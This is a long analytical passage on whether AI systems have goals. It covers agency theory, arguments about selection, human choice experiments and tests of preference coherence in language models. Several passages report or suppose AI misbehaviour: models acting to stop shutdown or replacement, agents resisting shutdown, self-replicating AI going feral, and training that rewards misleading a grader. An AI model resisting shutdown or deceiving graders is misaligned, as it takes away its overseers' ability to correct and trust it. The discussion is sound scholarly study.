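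A person whose body predicts a temperature of 37°C will die if it strays too far from that, and some philosophers think that all purpose comes from this need to stay alive. After training, a network usually receives no more rewards and does not break down without them. This suggests that it has no needs, but an agent without needs may still keep trying to make a test pass.

Whether a system makes its predictions come true depends largely on how closely its actions are tied to their results. A person reaching for a mug can correct her hand within a fraction of a second. A chatbot may never get feedback on whether its advice worked, while a coding agent gets feedback whenever it runs the program. In this respect the agent is more like the person than like the chatbot, even though the same network may be running in both.

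People also learn lasting lessons from their actions. A woman who falls ill after drinking from a tap may never want to drink from it again. An AI agent's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it loses the lesson when the session ends unless it has kept notes. This doesn't disqualify it as an active inference agent, since Junker and colleagues found few models of active inference in which preferences change with experience. But it means an agent with a harmful tendency may repeat the same mistake in every new session until its developers retrain it.

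## Living bodies and the need to stay alive

A mouse, unlike a stone, has to work to stay in existence. It must eat, breathe and keep warm, because its body is always breaking down and only its own activity renews it. Philosophers call this condition precariousness. Those who trace all purpose to it say that things can go well or badly for the mouse because it can die, whereas a language model's parameters sit unharmed on a disk whether or not anyone runs them. A critic of AI risk who agrees can point to a real difference between people and machines. The difference wasn't made up for this argument, because the idea is decades older than language models like ChatGPT.

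### From metabolism to purpose

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed the idea in the 1960s. An organism keeps replacing its matter, so it persists as a process rather than as a fixed collection of material, and that process has to continue. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal," in a passage quoted in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). He said that an artifact's identity comes from people, while an organism's identity is its own. A clock, for example, counts as a single thing with a purpose only because people treat it as one.

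Andreas Weber and the biologist Francisco Varela later combined this with autopoiesis, a theory of life that Varela and Humberto Maturana had proposed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Weber and Varela argued that such a system has purposes of its own, because its surroundings matter to its survival. Sugar, for instance, is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it, such as a bacterium.

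In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account. Self-production is all or nothing, and a starving cell still produces itself, as a thriving one does. Autopoiesis may therefore explain why death is bad for the cell, but not why the cell would do anything about hunger. To fill the gap, Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that one is nearing the limits of survival and to respond before reaching them, as people do when they shiver long before the cold could kill them.

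### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a test for agency. They found that most definitions of an agent describe a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and they drew three conditions from this.

The first, *individuality*, requires a system to define its own boundary with its surroundings, without relying on an observer to do so. *Normativity* requires the system's own organisation to set a standard that its activity can fail to meet. Planets don't meet this requirement, because they cannot fail to obey gravity.

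The remaining condition, *interactional asymmetry*, requires the system to be the source of what it does, which is surprisingly hard to define. An agent need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor does it have to dominate the course of events, because a diver in mid-air moves much like someone who fell off the same cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues use three equations instead:

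d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. According to the first two equations, each affects the other in a way that depends on background conditions, some of which *p* represents. According to the third, the system sometimes changes those conditions, which the environment typically does not do. For example, the diver's leg muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down.

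A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces its parts and its membrane, and this makes sugar good for it and certain poisons bad. It steers towards the sugar and away from the poisons.

### Language models and agents with tools

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same test to language models. The table combines their verdicts with some from the 2009 paper.

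| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Mostly no | No |
| Language model with tools and memory | No | Partly | No |

A language model does not count as an individual because people build, power and maintain it, and nothing it does while running renews it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the network, the text passing through it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

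The model fails on normativity because its standards come from a training penalty that people chose, and it is in no danger if it falls short of them. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model can often find mistakes in its own answer when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This evidence is now weaker, since models trained to reason at length often stop and correct themselves. But a model that corrects itself is still in no danger if it is wrong, so their main point holds.

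Asymmetry is less clear-cut. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model answering a prompt to something rolling downhill. But each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, and with memory, plans and tools it can change the conditions under which it acts. An agent that gives itself access to a new folder does this, much as the diver did.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within pre-programmed objectives. But a bacterium inherited its objectives and did not choose them either. Jonas's followers can answer that, however the bacterium came to need sugar, it needs it now because it will die without it. A coding agent does not need its tests to pass in any comparable way.

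This difference is real, but it lies mostly in individuality and normativity. Tools and memory improve a model's score on asymmetry, the criterion that matters most to someone worried about what an agent will do to a computer network. Barandiaran and Almendros don't treat their verdict as reassuring. They complain that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics overlook the models' abilities and risks.

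### Dying for a cause

If purposes come from the need to stay alive, it is odd that people give up their lives for a religion, a country or a stranger's child. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that human beings have a second kind of identity, made of habits. Playing the piano strengthens the habit of playing, and a person's habits, interests and plans support one another much as the parts of a cell do. This identity has its own norms. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence properly because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. Someone might likewise die for a cause because she could not give it up and remain the person she is.

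This answer explains martyrs better than it explains small desires. A man who wants a coffee is hardly defending his identity, and if every passing want counts as defending it, the theory rules nothing out. The answer also makes the theory less useful to critics of AI risk, because the theory now requires only a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, not metabolism, and a machine might have such a pattern. Most current agents don't, because their parameters stay fixed while they work. An agent that writes notes on how its later sessions should behave is a little closer. So is a model whose developers keep training it on its own successful work, although the developers run that loop and can stop it.

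Contraception raises a different problem, this one for the view that human goals are really about spreading genes. Boudry, who thinks AI systems lack goals like ours, addresses it in an essay for Human Progress. He writes that evolution gave people more immediate goals, such as food, sex, status and friendship, which tended to lead to children in the conditions our ancestors lived in. It did not give them, or other creatures, a wish to spread their genes. Even staying alive is not always among a creature's aims, since a honeybee dies when it stings.

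Evolution selected for reproduction, but couples who use contraception still want sex. A process that selects for one result can therefore produce a creature that wants something else, and keeps wanting it when it no longer leads to that result. This makes it harder to infer an AI system's goals from the score its developers trained it to maximise.

### Wild and domestic selection

Boudry has another argument that machines lack interests. Some moths have markings that fool predators. The moths don't know this, but the genes for the markings become more or less common depending on how well the markings work. To Boudry, this feedback gives the genes an interest in the deception. He sees no such feedback in a deployed language model, whose future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

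The comparison leaves out training. If a model gets a high score by misleading a grader, the training procedure makes similar answers more likely, so the tendency to mislead spreads because misleading worked. After deployment the feedback may stop, but the tendency remains, just as a moth's markings would still fool birds if people stopped the moth from breeding.

Boudry's argument grew out of an exchange about natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution could make the most influential future AI agents selfish. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and those differences are at least partly inherited. Hendrycks thinks that AI development meets these conditions and that competition will weaken the safety measures that might restrain selfishness.

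Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders who kill aggressive dogs, or stop them from breeding, produce meek ones. Similarly, companies decide which AI systems to build, copy and retire, and GPT-5 did not arise because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild. Engineers also borrow improvements from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes. Boudry and Friederich don't conclude that domesticated AI is safe, because people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing.

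The dog comparison is a good reason not to expect AI systems to be selfish just because they compete. It does not show that they have no goals, because a husky still wants food even though breeders control its reproduction. Boudry could answer that dogs inherited their appetites from wolves, while AI systems have no wild ancestors. That would explain why a model has no hunger, but the model could still have acquired other goals in training.

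Boudry and Friederich allow for such goals. They expect developers to build systems with situational awareness, which know what they are, how people trained them and how they affect the world. They say people would have to regard such systems as agents in something close to the full human sense. They would call such a system selfish if its own survival were one of its unconditional goals, and they don't add that it must have evolved in the wild. In their joint paper, a history of selection helps to predict which goals a system will have, whereas Boudry later treats it as a condition for having interests at all. Friederich may not agree with that later claim. In a forum post, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry describes Friederich as much more worried about AI than Boudry is.

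Boudry accepts that the safeguard could fail. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", as escaped animals do, and wild selection could begin. *Evolvable AI* (Viktor Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. It reports that in ecosystem scenarios selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Boudry supports the paper's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that natural selection works as well in computers as in living things. His account therefore implies that a machine could come to have interests without a living body.

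A drive to survive could also arise without selection. An agent that is trying to finish a task has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't finish otherwise. The joint paper sets this argument aside, but Boudry answers it in the Human Progress essay by saying that developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that remain open to further instructions. The advice is sensible, but developers shape a network's goals through training and cannot simply write such a condition into them. In some tests, language models have acted to stop people from shutting them down or replacing them. Boudry explains this behavior as role-play.

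### Whether training counts as selection

Teleosemantics, a theory developed by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau from the 1980s onwards, uses selection to explain what mental states are about. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Inner states can have functions too. Frogs have the state that triggers snapping only because it led earlier frogs to food, so the state misfires when a frog snaps at a passing pellet. On this theory, a desire for water is roughly a state whose function is to get its owner water.

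An example from Donald Davidson shows how teleosemantics differs from the views descended from Jonas. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. Under either theory, the copy would get hungry and go to the fridge for food. A follower of Jonas can say that he wants food, because his body will fail without it. A strict teleosemanticist has to say that he wants nothing, at least at first, because nothing in him has a history of selection.

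A trained network has a history, but it may be the wrong kind. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several lines of reasoning and the training procedure rewards each based on how it compares with the others. The lines of reasoning vary, and training makes the successful kinds more common. But none of them reproduces, so a teleosemanticist who thinks selection requires reproduction would not count this as selection.

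Insisting on reproduction is difficult because people learn many of their desires, such as a taste for chess, rather than inheriting them. One solution, defended by the philosopher Justin Garson, is to count selective retention as well, as when some connections between neurons survive at the expense of others. By that standard, training could give functions to a network's inner states. Another solution is to say that learned desires get their functions from the brain's capacity to learn, which evolved by natural selection. That would separate people from networks, because engineers designed the procedure that trains a network.

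Even if training does count, and teleosemantics therefore implies that a network has desires, engineers may not be able to use the theory to work out what those desires are for. Suppose a coding agent was rewarded when its programs passed their tests, which usually meant that the programs worked. The function of the resulting state might be to produce working programs, to pass tests or to earn high scores, and the training history may fit all three. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question, whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small dark moving things.

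### Parts that care

Daniel Dennett argued for most of his career that a mind is a team of parts that each do a simpler job than the whole, down to parts so simple that a machine could replace them. Late in life he suspected that the parts must themselves have something like needs. According to *Questioning Computationalism*, he compared a computer chip to a communist economy, in which every transistor gets its power regardless of how useful it has been. He thought the brain is more like a capitalist economy, because neurons have to work for their food.

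Dennett took this idea from Terrence Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature*, which looks for the origin of purpose in chemistry. Suppose a chemical reaction makes its own catalysts but would soon stop as they drift apart, and one of its by-products assembles into a shell. The shell keeps the catalysts together, and the reaction supplies material for the shell, so each process helps the other to last. Deacon thinks more elaborate purposes developed from pairs of processes like this. Jerry Fodor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, suspected that its difficult terminology hid places where Deacon had assumed what he needed to prove.

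*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, goes further and claims that complex desires must be built from simpler ones. (A homunculus is a little person inside the head.) Its two arguments compare a typical corporation with a volunteer club. The first is that the corporation still aims at profit when an employee leaves, but the club's aims come from what its members want, so they shift when a member leaves. The speaker thinks genuine minds are like the club. The second is that the club is harder to fool. Someone could satisfy the corporation's goal by altering figures in a spreadsheet, but to satisfy the club he would have to fool each member about what she cares about. If the speaker is right, AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, have only thin goals, however much they know.

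The comparison with people isn't exact. People who receive a kidney transplant gain living parts with needs of their own, but they usually keep the same aims. Counting only parts of the brain may not solve the problem, because a neuron needs oxygen and glucose, and it is hard to see how any number of such needs would add up to wanting to see the Alps. A defender of the theory would have to explain the stages between a cell's needs and a person's aims.

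*Desire homuncularism* also claims that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to switch off safely. The corporation is an awkward example for this claim, because it goes on seeking profit as its staff come and go, while the club can lose interest when a few members leave. If an AI system resembles the corporation, replacing some of its parts may not change what it pursues. A system that would be satisfied by forged figures can also still do harm while it looks for a way to forge them.

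### Making a machine precarious

None of this makes purpose impossible for machines. *Desire homuncularism* allows that non-biological systems could have the right organisation, and Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment depends partly on actively resisting annihilation and continually renegotiating what the body is and does, not on having a body or moving it around. A program that could never move through space might therefore be more embodied than a walking robot.

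In a crude version, an agent would have to earn money to rent its computers, and the host would delete it if it fell behind. This would probably not satisfy Jonas's followers, because the agent's parts would not depend on its activity the way a cell's parts do. Engineers might come closer by storing the agent's parameters in memory that decays and leaving it to detect and repair the damage. Its errors would then have consequences for its existence. Whether it would care about those consequences is a separate question, which some philosophers would say depends on consciousness.

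Such a machine might have a good of its own, and people might then have duties towards it. Having a good of its own would not make it dangerous, since a program that only repaired its own memory inside a sealed computer would threaten nobody. An agent without a good of its own can still cause damage, for example by deleting a company's backups.

A kitten's survival is at stake, but it depends on what the mother does. An observer has to know how she will behave to predict what will happen next. Precariousness can therefore show who stands to gain or lose without showing what anyone will pursue. It might still make an agent more dangerous, because a precarious agent would have a reason to resist shutdown even after it had finished every task people gave it.

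## Choice experiments on people

Some critics say an AI system can't have real goals because its choices are inconsistent. Whether this is a fair test depends on how consistent people's choices are, which psychologists and economists have studied for more than fifty years. Economists use a person's choices to infer how she ranks her options, and call this ranking her revealed preferences. Even if we set aside the reversed readings that Armstrong and Mindermann described, this works only if some ranking fits her choices.

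### Choices that fit a ranking

Suppose a woman chooses between holidays two at a time, and picks the coast over the mountains and the mountains over the city. If her preferences are transitive, she will also pick the coast over the city. If she picks the city instead, her choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them. Someone could charge her a small fee to swap the city for the mountains, another to swap the mountains for the coast, and a third to swap the coast for the city. She would have paid three times and have the city again. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

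Three choices like these have eight possible outcomes, only two of which are circular. Someone who chose by coin toss would therefore avoid a circle three times out of four, so a useful test needs more options or many repetitions.

### Preference reversals

People also contradict their choices when someone asks them to name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

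| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | +$3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | +$3.94 |

The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the riskier one.

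The 173 students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the riskier bet. Among them, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. When students chose the riskier bet, they asked a higher price for the safer one only 6% of the time.

Carelessness cannot explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p* and sometimes misreports that preference, at one rate when choosing between bets and at another when pricing them. To fit the results, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25.

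Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, and that they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prizes affected the students' prices but not their choices, while the size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

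In a third experiment, 14 students received careful instructions and played for real money. They still asked a higher price for the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency to the 11 students who had shown it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after he explained how he could exploit the inconsistency to take their money repeatedly. If a student priced the riskier bet above at $7.50 and the safer one at $3.90, he could sell her the riskier bet for $7.50, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.90, gaining $3.60 each time. The other two students refused to change anything.

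Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so it was not limited to students. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that such reversals did not matter for economics. They suspected, among other things, that participants had too little money at stake to think carefully, or had no real preference between the bets. So they paid some participants according to their answers and let everyone say that they were indifferent. Reversals followed 56% of choices of the safer bet without payment and 70% with payment.

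Later researchers had more success in making reversals rarer. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether with doing so in 1996, in experiments where people bid in repeated auctions. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of randomness in people's choices and the way the experimenter asks the question.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can also change people's choices, an effect psychologists call framing. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group had the same options, described by the number of deaths. They could let 400 people die for certain or take a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and only 22% chose the certain option.

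This result has replicated well. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which dozens of research teams repeated well-known experiments, tested it on more than 6,000 people and found an effect in the same direction, about half as large as the original. Its meaning is less settled. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and he found no framing effect when he specified "exactly 200", but other researchers dispute his explanation. Each participant in the original experiment saw only one version, so the result shows that wording influences people, but not that anyone contradicted herself.

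### Preferences made to order

Slovic came to think that people often have no ranking or price stored in their heads and construct one when asked. Their method depends on the question, so different questions can produce conflicting answers. He and Lichtenstein were already close to this view in 1971, when they warned against inferring people's values from either bids or choices alone. One of their students said he had used "two different models" for the two tasks. The student thought both were good enough for betting and would not change them.

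This is some of the best evidence for Chater's claim that people improvise their motives, and other experiments have led people to defend choices they did not make. But the bets were unfamiliar, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had deliberately matched their average results, so a small influence could change which one a person chose. The same students would presumably have preferred winning $16 to winning $4 however anyone asked, so a person can have a stable desire for money and still make up the price of an unfamiliar bet on the spot.

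### Variation without contradiction

In 1969 Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles were circular. He used five gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before. Someone comparing two neighbouring gambles might ignore the small difference in chances and take the larger prize, but prefer the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last.

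Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted 110 studies since 1985 that cite Tversky as having shown that people violate transitivity or models of rational choice in general. They argue that his evidence is much weaker than it looks. They describe a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. When he offers her two places to meet, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices seem circular because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but it changes with the building.

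If someone always chooses by some transitive ranking, even one that changes, her choices must satisfy this inequality for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce his choices, even though they look more orderly than hers.

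Regenwetter and colleagues repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and added two more sets of gambles. Each student chose between every pair in a set 20 times, which gave 54 results, one per student for each set. Only two results broke the inequalities by more than chance would explain, and both came from the same student. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants clearly broke the inequalities, although he had picked those eight from a larger group because they seemed prone to circular choices.

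In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people's majority choices were circular in a predictable way. Jim's adviser's majority choices are circular too, so this doesn't prove that anyone's preferences were circular at a given moment. But the predictability suggests that some people compare gambles one feature at a time, as Tversky thought. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice with the assumption that they keep one ranking for a while and occasionally make mistakes. According to *Risky decision making*, however, recent studies by both Birnbaum's and Regenwetter's groups failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

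A person can pass Regenwetter's test without having stable preferences. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. The test can rule out one kind of disorder, but showing that people's choices are orderly takes other evidence.

People's choices can be inconsistent in three ways, which matter differently for the question of goals. If a man gives different answers to the same question in the same circumstances, with no pattern, his choices are noisy. If his answer changes predictably with the circumstances or the wording, it depends on context. This may be sensible, as when Jim's adviser picks the nearest place, or hard to defend, as when a doctor recommends a treatment because a leaflet gives survival rates instead of death rates. He contradicts himself only if he holds, at the same time and about the same options, preferences that no ranking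 can fit. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, nine of the 11 students revised an answer when they saw the conflict. Their reversals look more like unnoticed dependence on context than settled contradictions.

### A score for consistency

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured how orderly the choices of 1,182 Dutch adults were. Each participant made 25 decisions about dividing points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account could earn money. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next.

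Suppose that in one round a woman can have at most 100 blue points or 50 red ones, or a mixture, so each red point she takes means giving up two blue ones. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. She could have had 40 blue and 20 red with 20% of her budget left over, so she seems to prefer the mixture she took. In another round the limits are 50 blue or 100 red, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red, though her earlier mixture would have left 20% of her budget unused. If she always prefers more points to fewer, no single ranking of the mixtures fits both choices.

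A person's score is the largest fraction of their budgets at which their choices show no such conflict. Hers is 0.80 because the conflict disappears once both budgets shrink by 20%. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. About 23% of the real participants had no conflicts, and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for treating someone as nearly consistent. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley with 50 decisions, students and staff averaged 0.954. People are therefore much more consistent than random choosers, but most do not maximise anything exactly.

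A high score doesn't mean the choices were good. A person who put every point into the blue account in every round would score 1, although she would often buy the more expensive points for no reason. To catch such behaviour, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts swapped places. The average score fell to 0.733 on this stricter test.

Households also had more wealth when the person who managed their money had a higher score, by 15–19% per standard deviation after allowing for income, education and other differences. This suggests that the score reflects a general ability, although something else might make people both consistent and wealthy. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) checks more directly whether the ability is general by scoring the same people in different settings.

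### From one situation to another

Psychologists have had a similar argument about character. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. Children who cheated in one situation were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in another. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued from this and similar studies that personality traits predict behaviour badly, since correlations between what people do in different situations rarely exceed about 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

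Seymour Epstein replied that researchers were comparing single acts, which are mostly noise. If the correlation between any two acts is *r*, the expected correlation between averages of *n* acts is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If single acts correlate at *r* = 0.2, averages of 20 acts should correlate at 0.83. Epstein found a similar improvement in people's daily records of their feelings and behaviour. So people do differ in lasting ways, as Epstein argued, even though Mischel was right that one act is a poor predictor of the next.

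Mischel later looked for patterns in how people respond to particular situations. At a summer camp, he and Yuichi Shoda found that one child might reliably become aggressive when other children teased him, and another when an adult told him off. Two such children could be equally aggressive on average but need quite different handling. Behaviour that depends on context can therefore be stable if the same context keeps producing the same response.

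None of these studies measured aims directly, and similar behaviour is a poor test of an aim, because one aim can require different behaviour in different situations. A woman who wants to become a doctor may study quietly in the library, argue with a bank about a loan and move to another city. Long-term studies of the kinds of work people like come closer to measuring aims. In 2005, Douglas Low and colleagues reviewed such studies and found that these interests are already fairly stable in adolescence and become more stable in early adulthood.

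### What a fair test could ask of AI

People can complete long projects even when their choices are often inconsistent. A walker who steps towards a town 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time will be about 200 steps closer after 1,000 steps, although two of her steps picked at random will point in opposite directions nearly half the time. The chance that she will be no closer is less than one in a billion. In much the same way, people who contradict themselves about bets still finish degrees and pay off mortgages, with help from deadlines, contracts and friends who remind them of their goals.

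The walker succeeds because her mistakes are random and none of them is final. If she turned round whenever it rained, she might spend a wet month walking the wrong way. So for long-term aims, it matters less how often someone's choices conflict than whether the conflicts cancel out. Researchers testing an AI system should ask it the same question many times to measure noise, then change the wording and setting to see whether its preferences shift in a consistent direction. People and a simulated random chooser should answer the same questions.

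Demanding perfect coherence from a language model would be unfair, since more than three-quarters of the Dutch participants would fail. If a model scored about 0.88 on their budget task, that score would not show that it lacks preferences. But a high score would not show that it has lasting aims either, because a program with a single fixed rule can score 1. Researchers have begun to give language models many of these tests, which take only minutes or hours. The evidence that people have lasting aims comes mostly from what they do over months and years, so a fair test of whether an AI agent has them would also have to follow it through long projects, with the kinds of interruptions and changes of setting that people face.

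## Choice experiments on language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of times which of two outcomes it prefers, and each time the model answers without remembering its earlier choices. Since 2025 several groups have used such questions to test whether a model's choices fit a ranking. They disagree about how closely the choices do, and few have asked people the same questions.

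### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made a claim that several later studies test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones. Each model was asked which state of the world it would prefer and could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

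They then looked for the utilities that best fit these frequencies. In their formula, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a mug 0 and a parking fine −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot over the mug 84% of the time, the mug over the fine 84% of the time, and the parrot over the fine 98% of the time. If utilities fitted to some pairs also predict the choices in other pairs, the model behaves as if it had one ranking and some noise. The noise alone would make these three choices circular about 4% of the time.

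The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, compared with 25% if the choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. The largest models named their top-ranked option over 60% of the time when they could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger. Some of these values were alarming. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

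An older study had a similar result. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget decisions like those the Dutch participants made, and it scored higher for consistency than people who did the same tasks. The model is now outdated, and its score depended on how the researchers worded the choices.

Mazeika and colleagues' method also hides some inconsistency. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it look perfectly indifferent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instead counts an answer that changes with the order as a failure to have a preference.

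### Outcomes that improve and lose

Someone who would rather have a decent car than a week in Spain should also prefer an excellent car to that week. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on this principle. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then had the models choose between every step and each of the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and outside statement if it never chose the ladder's outcome less often as that outcome improved.

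Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning, that is, working through the question in writing before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
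| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |

Reasoning helped five of the six. Size did not consistently help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. This is evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but it is not decisive. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

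When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. The contradictions appeared only when the models compared each step with a statement from outside the ladder. People can contradict themselves in a similar way. In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware. Those who saw only one set offered more for 24 intact pieces than for a larger set that contained the same 24, a few more intact pieces and several broken ones. Those who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

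There is no human pass rate to compare with the 59.5%, and the test is so strict that people might do badly. Suppose a woman's true chance of choosing an outcome rises steadily from 20% to 80% over the seven steps, and she makes each comparison 20 times. Each step would appear to go the wrong way about one time in five by chance, so she would usually fail. Chance is a weaker explanation for the models' failures, because the researchers used a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from the models' answers.

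The test is lenient in one respect, because a model that ignores the improvements altogether also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step. With reasoning on, only 58% of its results showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. So its high score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

### The order of the options

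*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to giving models a human test by adapting an experiment on moral judgement by Regenwetter and colleagues. Five models had to say which of two wrongs was worse, such as hurting someone or betraying a group. The wrongs covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity, and the models saw each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

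In 60% of the sets, a single ranking predicted the model's more likely choice in every pair. In only 13% did the model follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. The choices in only 22% of the sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, as those of Jim's adviser did. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with one order and as the second least bad with the other.

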